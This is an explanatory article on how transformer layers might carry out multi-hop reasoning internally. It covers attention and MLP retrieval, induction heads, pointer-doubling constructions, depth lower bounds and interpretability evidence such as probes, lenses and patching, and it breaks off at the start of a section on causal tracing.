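# Multi-step reasoning across the layers of a transformer: how attention and MLP retrieval could build it, and the evidence for and against

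## What a transformer layer does and what the layered account claims

A transformer is a neural network that processes text through a stack of layers. Almost all large language models are transformers. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, predicts the next token. To produce a sentence, the model repeatedly appends the predicted token to the text and runs again.

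Some questions take more than one fact to answer. A person working out the capital of the state containing Dallas will usually think of Texas before Austin. A language model can often give "Austin" as its next token, without writing anything about Texas. It may have retrieved Texas inside the forward pass and used it, or it may have reached Austin another way, for instance because Dallas and Austin often appear together in its training text.

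The layered account explains how a model could reach an intermediate step, such as Texas, before it writes a word. Attention gathers the relevant context, multilayer perceptron (MLP) sublayers retrieve stored facts, and later layers use what earlier layers retrieved. How far this account holds matters to anyone who monitors a model by reading its written reasoning, because steps the model completes internally don't appear in the text. It also bears on how long a chain of facts a model with a fixed number of layers can follow.

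### The residual stream and the two updates in a layer

The model starts by looking up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. This is the initial value of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps at every token position and updates layer by layer. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each sublayer reads from it through a linear projection (multiplication by a matrix of learned weights) and adds its output back in. A sublayer's output stays in the stream unless a later sublayer removes it. The layered account relies on this, since a fact that layer 10 retrieves may have to last until layer 20.

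Each layer makes two such additions, one from attention and one from the MLP. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write them like this, with $h_l$ for the residual stream as it enters layer $l$:

$$\hat{h}_l = h_l + \mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$$

$$h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat{h}_l))$$

Norm rescales the vector at each position to a standard size. The MLP takes $\hat{h}_l$ as its input, so it can use what attention in the same layer has just delivered. Attention runs before the MLP in each layer, so only attention in a later layer can move what the MLP retrieves to another position.

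After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at the final position and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities.

### Attention heads

An attention sublayer contains several heads, which run in parallel and whose outputs add up. A head moves information between token positions. It multiplies the residual stream vector $x_i$ at each position $i$ by three learned matrices:

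$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The query $q_i$ encodes what position $i$ is looking for, the key $k_i$ what it offers to be matched on, and the value $v_i$ what it passes on. To find out how much position $i$ should read from position $j$, the head takes the dot product of the query at $i$ and the key at $j$, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. Softmax then turns these scores into weights that are positive and sum to one:

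$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m)}$$

Finally the head takes a weighted sum of the values and uses a fourth matrix, $W_O$, to write the result into the residual stream at position $i$:

$$W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

The sums stop at $i$ because a position can draw only on itself and earlier text. (Working models also divide each dot product by a constant before the exponential.) Elhage and colleagues stress that queries and keys determine where a head reads, separately from $W_V$ and $W_O$, which determine what it moves. But in later layers, queries and keys come from a residual stream that earlier layers have changed, so one head's output can change where a later head reads. This is how the copying circuits called induction heads work.

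### MLP sublayers

The MLP sublayer works on each position separately. It consists of many units, each of which matches a pattern and then writes a vector. In a simple version,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_n \max(0,\; w_n \cdot x - b_n)\, u_n$$

Unit $n$ compares the residual stream with its pattern $w_n$. If the match exceeds the threshold $b_n$, the unit adds its output vector $u_n$, scaled by the excess; otherwise it adds nothing. GPT-style models replace the sharp corner at zero with a smoother curve, but the principle is the same.

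Experiments on the recall of single facts give some support to treating such a unit as an entry in a lookup table, with "Dallas" and "state wanted" as the pattern and "Texas" as the output, but there is probably not one unit per fact. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues had little success in finding MLP units that they could interpret individually. Later work found that a typical unit responds to several unrelated things. If an MLP stores the fact about Dallas, it most likely spreads it across many units that also have other uses.

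### Hops, bridge entities and the four claims

A hop is one lookup in a chain, such as from a city to its state. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, treat each relation as a function that takes one entity to the next:

$$e_{i+1} = r_i(e_i)$$

For the Dallas question, $e_0$ is Dallas, $r_0$ is "the state containing", $e_1$ is Texas, $r_1$ is "the capital of" and $e_2$ is Austin. Texas is the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that links the two hops. A four-hop question has three bridge entities.

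Latent reasoning is reasoning in the model's activations (the numbers it computes during a forward pass), with no intermediate step written out. In a chain of thought, the model writes its steps as text before it answers. The wording of a question can decide which of the two an experiment tests. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which the model must find one person's birth year from a statement that two people were born in the same year. Asking directly for the year tests latent reasoning, while first asking who shares the person's birth year splits the task into two explicit one-hop questions. The paper also notes that the two abilities are independent and can multiply each other. If one model takes two hops silently for each step it writes and another takes only one, the first could in principle follow a chain of facts twice as long with the same amount of writing.

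Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of work on multi-step reasoning, describe latent reasoning as something like an internal chain of thought spread across the model's depth. Liu and colleagues give a stricter version, the "hop-aligned circuits hypothesis", in which a subset of layers carries out each hop and the subsets follow one another in the order of the hops. The layered account comes down to four claims that experiments can test:

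1. The model computes the intermediate results. Something in its activations stands for Texas.
2. The results appear in the right order, Texas before Austin.
3. Later layers use the earlier results. Replace Texas with California inside the model, and the answer should become Sacramento.
4. Harder problems use more layers, so a four-hop question should draw on deeper layers than a two-hop one.

If the model does compose its answers from smaller ones, the claims about order and depth follow from the architecture. Csordás and colleagues point out that a standard transformer has no loop across its layers, so a step can use an earlier step's result only if it happens in a later layer. This also limits how many steps latent reasoning can take. Pan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a transformer of constant depth cannot solve inherently serial problems in which the number of steps grows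 with the input. A chain of thought raises this limit because every written token starts another pass through the whole stack.

Any of the claims can fail while others hold. A model might compute Texas and never use it, or use it on easy questions without using more layers on hard ones.

### A toy example

The following two-layer model is invented for illustration and is far simpler than any real one. Its prompt is "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with one token per word. The residual stream has five named entries at each position: "Dallas", "state wanted", "capital wanted", "Texas" and "Austin". At the start, "Dallas" is 1 at the word "Dallas", "state wanted" is 1 at the word "state", and "capital wanted" is 1 at the word "capital". All other entries are 0, and the model uses no normalisation.

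In layer 1, an attention head at the Dallas position has a query that matches the key at "state". Suppose this match scores 6 and the six other positions in view score 0. The weight on "state" is then $e^6/(e^6+6)$, or about 0.985, which can be rounded to 1. The head copies "state wanted" to the Dallas position, where two entries now equal 1. An MLP unit there adds them and subtracts a threshold:

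$$\max(0,\; 1 + 1 - 1.5) = 0.5$$

The unit's output vector scales this by 2, so the unit writes "Texas" with a value of 1. With only one of its inputs present, the unit would compute max(0, 1 − 1.5) = 0 and write nothing, so the threshold makes it respond only to the combination.

In layer 2, two attention heads at the last position, "is", copy information from earlier words. One copies the "Texas" entry from the place name, and the other copies "capital wanted" from "capital". A second MLP unit, of the same form as the Texas unit, receives 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, doubles it and writes "Austin". The unembedding then gives "Austin" the highest score.

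If the two MLP units swap layers and the heads stay where they are, the model never produces "Austin". In layer 1, the Austin unit writes nothing because it requires "Texas" and "capital wanted" at the same position, and no position has both. In layer 2, attention runs first. The entry for "Texas" is still 0, so the heads bring only "capital wanted" to the last position. The Texas unit then runs at the Dallas position, where "Dallas" and "state wanted" are both present, and writes "Texas" there, but no layer remains to move it to the last position.

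The swapped model stores the same facts in the same two units, and its Texas unit gives the right result. A third layer with its own copies of the Texas-carrying head and the Austin unit would repair the chain. A real model may have the same problem on a larger scale. If it stores a fact only in an early layer, it may be unable to use that fact when a question needs it as the second hop.

The layered account can also fail in the opposite way. If we add a head that carries "Dallas" to the last position, and a unit there that matches "Dallas" and "capital wanted" and writes "Austin", the model answers correctly whether or not it computes Texas. Researchers call such a route a shortcut, and nobody could tell the two models apart from the answer alone.

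### Methods that read an activation

Researchers have to look inside the model to tell them apart. The easiest way is the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to an intermediate residual stream, as if the remaining layers added nothing, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer with examples on the open model Gemma 3 4B, applies it to the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The words "spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26 of 34, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

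The logit lens relies on middle layers representing information in the same form as the last layer, and often they do not. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic researchers propose a correction called the Jacobian lens, which first multiplies the activation by a matrix that approximates the average effect of all the later layers. On the Gemma prompt, the Jacobian lens ranks "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, several layers before the logit lens shows the word at all. The layer at which a fact "appears" therefore depends partly on the lens, which makes the claim about order harder to test.

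A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on activations with known labels, such as whether the text is in Spanish or whether a statement is true. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain that information in a form that a simple classifier can extract.

Patchscopes takes a hidden state (the residual stream at one position and layer) from one prompt and inserts it into another at the position of a placeholder token. The second prompt lists names followed by short descriptions, so the model continues the pattern by describing whatever the inserted state represents. Unlike a probe, the method needs no training, and it can identify entities in early layers.

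Liu and colleagues used Patchscopes to test the claim about order on questions of up to four hops, and one result seems to count against it. In Llama 3 8B, on four-hop questions, the final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity became readable at the subject of the question, at layer 5.6. On two-hop questions the order matched the layered account, with the bridge entity at 4.6 and the answer at 10.1. Early layers produce noisy descriptions that can name the right entity by accident, although the inversion survived the researchers' filters. More fundamentally, the averages measure when an answer can first be read, but not whether the model relies on it at that point.

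### Readable is not the same as used

The swapped toy model shows the difficulty in its simplest form. After layer 2, the Dallas position contains "Texas", but deleting it does not change the output because no later component reads from that position. A reading method would correctly show that the model had computed the bridge entity, but not how the model arrives at its output.

Finding out what a model uses requires an intervention. In activation patching, researchers replace an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run, then measure how the output changes. For example, they might put a single activation from a clean prompt into a run on a corrupted prompt. If this restores the right answer, that activation carried information needed for the answer. Researchers can also put a corrupted activation into the clean run. When Liu and colleagues did this, corrupting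 early activations at the last tokens of the question had a much weaker effect in Llama 3 8B than corrupting the subject. In GPT-J, a weaker model, the early last-token activations mattered more. The early readable answer may therefore contribute little to Llama 3's output, which somewhat weakens the inversion as an objection to the layered account.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied the gap between what a probe can decode and what a model uses, in a task where the right procedure is known. They trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer to close nested brackets. A probe could read how deeply nested each position was, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth on harder versions of the task. Removing the directions that the probe had found did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the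 second layer's attention from each closing bracket to its matching opener reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link reduced it by about one. Depth may still play a part, because further interventions suggested that the attention head uses the directions found by the probe to determine where to attend.

The same gap exists in a language model of ordinary size. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder (a second network that breaks activations into many simpler parts) to split the direction of a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B into features. Only about 12 percent of the features most aligned with the probe were also among those the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive to. Removing these shared features flipped 13 to 27 percent of answers, depending on the number removed. Removing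 features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. On held-out statements, the shared features flipped 12 percent and the probe-only features 8.5 percent, so it is more certain that the shared features have a larger effect than how much larger it is.

A model can use a readable fact in some tasks and not in others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given passages in a language that the text never named. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" was readable in the activations in all four tasks. The researchers then replaced the internal representation of Spanish with that of French. The model now said French when asked to name the language, and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But it still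 continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the text.

An exchange of this sort directly tests whether later layers use earlier results, and the same paper applies it to two-hop questions. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. When the representation of "spider" is replaced with that of "ant", it answers 6. Across 50 such questions, the exchange produced the matching new answer in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 percent on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The researchers also found that exchanging the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than exchanging the answer did, which is hard to reconcile with the possibility that the vector for "spider" simply contains some "8". The failures could mean that the model took a shortcut, or only that the lens captured its representation of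 the animal imperfectly.

Failing to decode the bridge entity is also weak evidence that the model didn't use it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa (2025)* describes vision transformers that count objects in images. Patching the object positions in middle layers changed the model's count, although probes could recover little about the count there. In the final layer, probes read the count well from the object positions, but patching them no longer affected the prediction. Patching can also show that a position matters without showing what information it carries. To establish that a model used Texas as an intermediate step, an experiment has to identify Texas in the activations and show that changing it changes the answer in the way the second hop predicts.

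## Chains written in the prompt: induction heads and repeated lookup

The Dallas question requires a model to recall facts from its training. Chains whose links all appear in the prompt are easier to study, because the model doesn't have to recall anything and can rely almost entirely on attention. The shortest such chain is a kind of copying. If a text has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" comes up again, "Dursley" is a good guess for the next word. Elhage and colleagues call an attention head that makes such guesses an induction head. Their models had no MLP sublayers, and these heads developed only in those with at least two layers.

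### Why copying takes two layers

When token A is followed by B and A appears again later, an induction head predicts B. For example, if each word is one token, the head predicts "Dursley" after "Mrs Dursley met Mrs".

1. In layer 1, a previous-token head at each position attends to the position before it and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. The vector at "Dursley" now contains two pieces of information: the token here is "Dursley", and the token before it is "Mrs".
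2. In layer 2, the induction head at the last position computes its query from the token there, "Mrs". Its keys read what the previous-token head wrote, so the best match is the key at "Dursley".
3. The head copies the token at the matched position, "Dursley", to the last position and so raises its logit.

In layer 1, keys contain no information about the preceding token. A head there could match the second "Mrs" to the first, but it would then copy "Mrs" rather than the token after it. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves this limit formally.

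The one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues examined copied more crudely, putting earlier tokens wherever general statistics made them plausible, which led to odd errors. For example, if a head attends from "in" or "at" back to "keep", it can help complete "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". But its output depends only on the word it reads, "keep", so it also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely.

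An induction head can work on a pair of tokens that never appeared together in training. When Elhage and colleagues gave a two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, the induction heads still attended to the right positions, even though the usual statistics of which token follows which didn't apply.

### Query, key and value composition

The previous-token head influences the induction head through its keys. To write this down, it helps to combine each head's four matrices into two, $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. A head's matching score between positions $i$ and $j$ is then $x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j$. If head $h_1$ in layer 1 attends only to the previous position, the vector that layer 2 reads at $j$ includes $W_{OV}^{h_1} x_{j-1}$. The score of head $h_2$ in layer 2 therefore includes the term

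$$x_i^{\top}\; W_{QK}^{h_2}\, W_{OV}^{h_1}\; x_{j-1}$$

where $x_i$ and $x_{j-1}$ are the original token vectors. In an induction head, the matrix product in the middle gives a high score when these two tokens are the same. Elhage and colleagues call this key composition, and they describe two other ways for one head to feed another.

| Type | Matrix product | What the earlier head changes |
|---|---|---|
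| Query composition | $(W_{QK}^{h_2})^{\top} W_{OV}^{h_1}$ | What the later head's query matches |
| Key composition | $W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}$ | Which positions match that query |
| Value composition | $W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}$ | What the later head passes on |

Query and key composition change which positions the later head attends to. Value composition only moves the same information a second time, so the two heads act like a single head that can move it farther.

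Elhage and colleagues measured how strongly two heads compose by dividing the size of the relevant matrix product by the sizes of its two factors. In a two-layer model, they found substantial key composition between one head in the first layer and a few in the second, and little other composition. A software bug distorted their diagram of these measurements, and they later corrected it. But a test that didn't rely on the diagram also found that value composition mattered little. When they held all attention patterns fixed and removed every path through two heads in succession, the model's predictions got only slightly worse.

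### Evidence from training and from removing heads

Two-layer models without MLPs are much simpler than working language models. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) looked for induction heads in 34 transformers of various sizes. They defined an induction head as one that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises the logit of the token it attends to.

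They also measured in-context learning, which is how much a model's predictions improve as it reads more of a text. Their score compares the loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token) at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. Early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the improvement jumped from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. A gain of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th, as a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models, which developed no induction heads, showed little in-context learning.

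Things that appear together needn't cause one another, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. They let each head mix the key at a position with the key at the position before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own mixing weight $s$, between 0 and 1. The mixing does what the previous-token head did, without using a layer. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier in training. This is good evidence that the second layer had been necessary because it reads an intermediate result from the first, rather than because it adds parameters.

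Removing heads gave the strongest evidence. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. In small models with MLPs, the heads clearly contributed, but it was less certain that they accounted for most of the effect, because MLPs and attention can also produce it together. Olsson and colleagues ran no removals on their full-scale models, so for those they had only correlations, based on as few as 15 snapshots over the course of training. They point out that the jump in in-context learning might occur when a model first learns to compose layers, with induction heads as just one of the results. That would weaken their claim about in-context learning, but it would still be compatible with the layered account.

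Later researchers did remove such heads from ordinary language models. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) ranked heads by what they attend to, replaced the outputs of the top 1 or 3 percent with their averages, and compared the effect with that of replacing random heads in the same layers. It concluded that induction heads are essential for matching patterns in context, but it did not verify the circuit behind each head.

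*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tests the dependence between heads more directly. In its sequences, the right continuation depends on a hidden context as well as on the current token. The experimenters switched off the heads whose outputs revealed that context. Predictions got worse, and the induction heads, though left on, attended to the right token less often. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, switching off the same number of other heads had almost no effect. So induction heads in real language models also use information computed by other heads.

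### Several lookups in a row

An induction head follows one link. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, extended the task to $k$ links. For a sequence $X$, they define

$$\mathrm{find}^1(i) = \text{the largest } j \le i \text{ for which } X_{j-1} = X_i$$

$$\mathrm{find}^k(i) = \mathrm{find}^1(\mathrm{find}^{k-1}(i))$$

Each hop goes from the current token to its last earlier occurrence, then one place to the right, and the next hop starts from there. The answer to the $k$-hop task is the token at position $\mathrm{find}^k(i)$. In the paper's example, "baebcabebdea", the final "a" last appeared at position 6 and "b" follows it, so one hop gives the "b" at position 7. The last "b" before that is at position 4 and "c" follows it, so two hops give "c".

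The obvious method adds a layer for each hop. Sanford and colleagues proved that far fewer layers are enough, because the model can update every position in the prompt at the same time. Once each position has a pointer one hop back, it can read the pointer stored at that earlier position, which gives it a pointer two hops back. Repeating the step gives four hops, then eight.

The following 17-letter prompt, made up for illustration, contains a chain of eight hops:

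H I G H F G E F D E C D B C A B A

Layer 1 copies the previous token into each position. Layer 2 uses it as an induction head would, but stores the position it found as well as the letter. The final A, at position 17, points to the B at 16, which points to the C at 14, and so on in steps of two down to the I at position 2. The table shows how three of the pointers change.

| After layer | Hops covered | Pointer at 17 (A) | Pointer at 14 (C) | Pointer at 10 (E) |
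|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 16 (B) | 12 (D) | 8 (F) |
| 3 | 2 | 14 (C) | 10 (E) | 6 (G) |
| 4 | 4 | 10 (E) | 6 (G) | 2 (I) |
| 5 | 8 | 2 (I) | none | none |

In layer 3, position 17 reads position 16 and copies its pointer, 14. In layer 4, it reads position 14, whose pointer is now 10. In layer 5, it reads position 10 and copies its pointer, 2. The model reaches the answer, I, after five layers, whereas one hop per layer would take nine. It never visits D, F, G or H from position 17 because other positions have already followed those parts of the chain.

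For a head to read a particular position, its query has to match one key better than all the others. The proof places the $N$ positions evenly around a circle. The key at position $j$ is

$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi j}{N},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi j}{N}\right)$$

and the query has the same form, with the pointer in place of $j$. The dot product is 1 at the right position and at most $\cos(2\pi/N)$ elsewhere. That gap is tiny in a long prompt, so the head has to scale the scores up until softmax puts nearly all its weight on the right position. The pointer enters through the query and the head fetches another pointer through the value, so these layers use query and value composition, whereas layer 2 uses key composition.

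The construction needs only one head per layer, and its width doesn't grow with $k$ or the length of the prompt. Sanford and colleagues give its depth as $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$, which is five for $k = 8$. When $k$ is not a power of two, the construction needs one more layer than this. For $k = 3$ the formula gives three layers, but each pointer covers one hop after layer 2, so joining two pointers in layer 3 covers only two hops. Rounding the logarithm up instead of down gives the correct depth and doesn't change how depth grows with $k$.

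### Do trained models find the doubling method?

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will produce them. Sanford and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style transformers with two to six layers on prompts of 100 tokens, drawn from a four-letter alphabet, with $k$ from 0 to 16. The two-layer model could do one hop but had an error rate of at least 10 percent on longer chains. The three-layer model handled two hops, the four-layer model four, the five-layer model eight and the six-layer model sixteen, the longest chain they tested. Doubling the width and the number of heads helped about as much as adding one layer, but added many more parameters.

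The attention patterns also resemble the construction. In a six-layer model working on a 16-hop example, one head in layer 1 attended to the previous token and one in layer 2 to the position one hop back. In layers 3 to 6, the displayed heads attended to positions 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops back, whereas the construction uses 1, 2, 4 and 8. In a four-layer model, measured over many examples, layers 2 and 3 attended one hop back and layer 4 two hops back, as four hops require.

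These are correlations between attention patterns and the expected pointers. Sanford and colleagues did not change a pointer and check that the answer changed to match. The models might also solve the task in other ways. Each vector had 128 entries for a prompt of only 100 tokens, so a model might store much of the prompt in one place, and with only four letters it seldom has to look back far. They suggest this is why models that are too shallow for a task still do better than expected. However, the sharp doubling in chain length with each added layer is hard to explain unless the models follow the pointers.

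### Could fewer layers be enough?

Sanford and colleagues also argue that no transformer of modest width can do much better than logarithmic depth. Their argument relies on massively parallel computation, a theoretical model of large data systems in which many machines, each too small to hold the whole input, compute separately and exchange messages in rounds. Such a system can simulate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to the transformer's number of layers, so a very shallow transformer would give a very fast parallel algorithm.

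A transformer that solved the $k$-hop task with far fewer than $\log k$ layers would refute the well-known one-versus-two-cycle conjecture. The conjecture holds that machines with limited memory need a number of rounds that grows at least as fast as $\log k$ to tell a single cycle of $k$ nodes from two separate cycles of $k/2$ nodes. The proof turns such a graph into a prompt in which every two hops move along one edge, so $k$ hops cover $k/2$ edges. The walk then ends where it started if there are two cycles, but only halfway round if there is one, so solving the $k$-hop task distinguishes the two cases.

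The bound applies when $k$ grows as a power of the prompt length, up to about the square root of that length, and when width times number of heads stays below $k^{1-\epsilon}$ for some fixed $\epsilon > 0$. It needs some limit on width because the theory allows an MLP to compute any function of the vector at its position. A model wide enough to fit the whole prompt into one vector could therefore compute the answer with a single MLP.

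How far to trust such a conjecture became a more pressing question in October 2026. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) recounts that three standard assumptions behind lower bounds were refuted within a few weeks: the Exponential Time Hypothesis, its strong version, and the 3SUM conjecture. The first said that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time. The cycle conjecture concerns how many rounds of communication small machines need for a problem that one ordinary computer solves easily, so a faster algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't bear on it. *Simulations between Strongly Sublinear MPC and Node-Capacitated Clique* (2025) gives an equivalent form, that some problem solvable with logarithmic memory cannot be solved in fewer than logarithmically many rounds.

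On 12 October, two weeks before the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Chang and Quek (2026) still called the cycle conjecture "widely-believed" in *Improved Massively Parallel Shortest Path Computation*. The best general algorithm they cite for connectivity takes on the order of $\log D + \log\log n$ rounds, where $D$ is the longest distance between two nodes in the graph. On a long cycle, that is no better than logarithmic. So none of the three refutations removes the support for the depth bound, but wide belief in a conjecture is somewhat weaker evidence for it than it was in September.

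Sanford and colleagues prove some limits without relying on a conjecture. For a prompt of $N$ tokens, a recurrent network, which reads a text one token at a time and carries a fixed-size memory forward, needs either at least $k$ layers or a width at least on the order of $N/k^6$, so it cannot use the doubling method to save layers unless it is that wide. Unless it is similarly large, a one-layer transformer that writes out a chain of thought cannot use the method either and has to write at least $k$ tokens. For long prompts, a few extra layers can therefore replace a good deal of written reasoning.

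### What a fixed number of layers rules out

The theorem about serial problems that Pan and colleagues cite comes from Merrill and Sabharwal, and it is also conditional. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute only what constant-depth circuits of threshold gates can compute. (A threshold gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1.) Most theorists expect that such circuits cannot decide whether a graph is connected, but nobody has proved it.

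Circuits of this kind can compute parity, which is whether a string has an odd number of 1s, so Pan and colleagues are wrong to give it as another example of a problem out of reach. One layer of gates can test whether the string has at least one 1, at least two, at least three, and so on. Adding the results with alternating signs gives 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even one.

The circuit value problem is a safer example because it is harder. It asks for the output of a given logic circuit on a given input, and many computer scientists believe that it must be solved more or less in order. Solving it with a fixed-depth transformer would be an enormous parallel speedup. *Lower Bounds for the Distributed Computation of Graph Degeneracy and k-Core Decomposition* (Blin, Couto and colleagues, 2026) still listed even a modest speedup as an open question in November 2026, after the October refutations.

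Chen, Peng and Wu proved a limit in 2024 that requires no such assumption. For any fixed number of layers $L$, a decoder-only transformer (the type that generates text) can compose $L$ functions given in its prompt only if its width grows as a power of the prompt's length. One more layer makes the task exponentially easier. The doubling method still handles eight hops in five layers at constant width, so their composition task must be harder than the $k$-hop task in some way that prevents doubling.

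### Models that take one hop per layer

A model may not use doubling even when it could. Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to find paths in trees. The prompt lists the tree's edges and names a goal, and the model writes the path from the root to that goal. A node can have several children but only one parent, so working backwards from the goal is much easier.

According to Pan and colleagues, the model does just that. Attention heads that Brinkmann and colleagues call deduction heads climb the tree one level per layer. If the path runs from the root R through A, B, C, D and E to the goal G, three layers of climbing from G reach only C. But the heads also climb from other positions at the same time, and a climb that starts at C can reach R in the same three layers. The model stores these partial paths in what the researchers call register tokens and joins the paths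 later. If the joined paths still don't reach far enough, the model falls back on a rule of thumb that looks one step ahead from the current node.

Brinkmann and colleagues supported this description with causal interventions as well as probes, which is stronger evidence than the attention patterns in the $k$-hop models. The description closely fits the layered account, because later layers use intermediate results and the number of steps the model can chain depends on its depth. However, the evidence comes from one small model trained on one artificial task.

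In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer model with one head per layer on chains of one to four hops. In one of their tasks, each number gives how many places to jump back, until the chain reaches a letter. In a simplified prompt such as "n 1 1 1", three jumps of one place lead from the end to "n". The model works forward from the letter. The first layer copies "n" to the first "1", the second layer copies it from there to the second "1", and the third layer copies it to the last position.

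A test of the claim about order therefore has to examine positions other than the last, which receives nothing useful until the final answer arrives. A researcher who applied the logit lens only at the last position would see an answer with no intermediate step before it. The intermediate steps happen at other positions, in the reverse of the order in which a person would follow the chain.

In a second task the links are pairs of letters, and the second letter of each pair is also the first letter of an earlier pair. Here too Urrutia and colleagues describe $h$ hops as $h$ successive retrievals. The model had 12 layers for at most four hops, so it didn't need a faster method. With numbers, it learned one hop first and then two, three and four, as the necessary heads formed, whereas with letters it learned all four lengths almost together, because every length depended on a head in the last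 layer that formed late. The letter method also kept working on much longer prompts than the number method did. Urrutia and colleagues infer the successive retrievals from attention patterns on correctly solved prompts, so this evidence has the same weakness as the evidence for doubling.

All these ways of using fewer layers depend on having the links in the prompt. In the eight-hop example, position 10 had its own pointer by layer 2, three layers before position 17 needed what was stored there. But in the Dallas question, "Texas" is not in the prompt, so the model can't start looking up its capital at any position until it has retrieved Texas from its weights.

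## Recalling one stored fact

Given the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", GPT-2 predicts "Apple". The prompt doesn't contain the answer, so the model must recall it from its weights. This takes one hop, while the Dallas question takes two. On the layered account, MLP sublayers recall facts and attention only moves information between positions. Researchers have tested this account since 2020, at first on GPT-2 and other models of its generation. The evidence broadly supports it, but some attention heads also store facts, and recalling a single fact usually takes several layers.

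### MLP sublayers as key-value memories

The idea that MLPs store knowledge owes much to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out constant terms, they write the sublayer as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

This is the earlier unit-by-unit formula, with each unit's pattern renamed as a key $k_i$ and its output vector as a value $v_i$, where $f$ is $\max(0, \cdot)$ or a smoother curve. These keys and values are fixed weights, whereas an attention head computes its keys and values from each text. If $f$ were a softmax, the sum would work like attention over a list of stored entries. Without the softmax, one entry's weight doesn't reduce another's, and many entries can be active at once.

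To see what the entries contain, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 keys per layer, and sampled ten keys from each layer. For each key they collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most strongly, and graduate students found at least one pattern in every key's set. In layers 1 to 9 most patterns were superficial, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". Higher layers had more keys that responded to topics, such as television shows. In the upper layers the values were also related to their keys. A value's top token was the actual next word of its key's strongest example in up to 3.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.0004 percent by chance.

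A key for television shows is much less specific than an entry for one fact. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's entries, and in at least 68 percent of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every entry in it. The formula describes what an MLP computes, but one lookup combines hundreds of entries, so reading them one at a time may not reveal the fact. More recently, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) has defended studying the entries directly, despite the common preference for sparse autoencoders.

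### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where in the forward pass a particular fact is decisive. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs. For the Beats Music prompt it would go like this:

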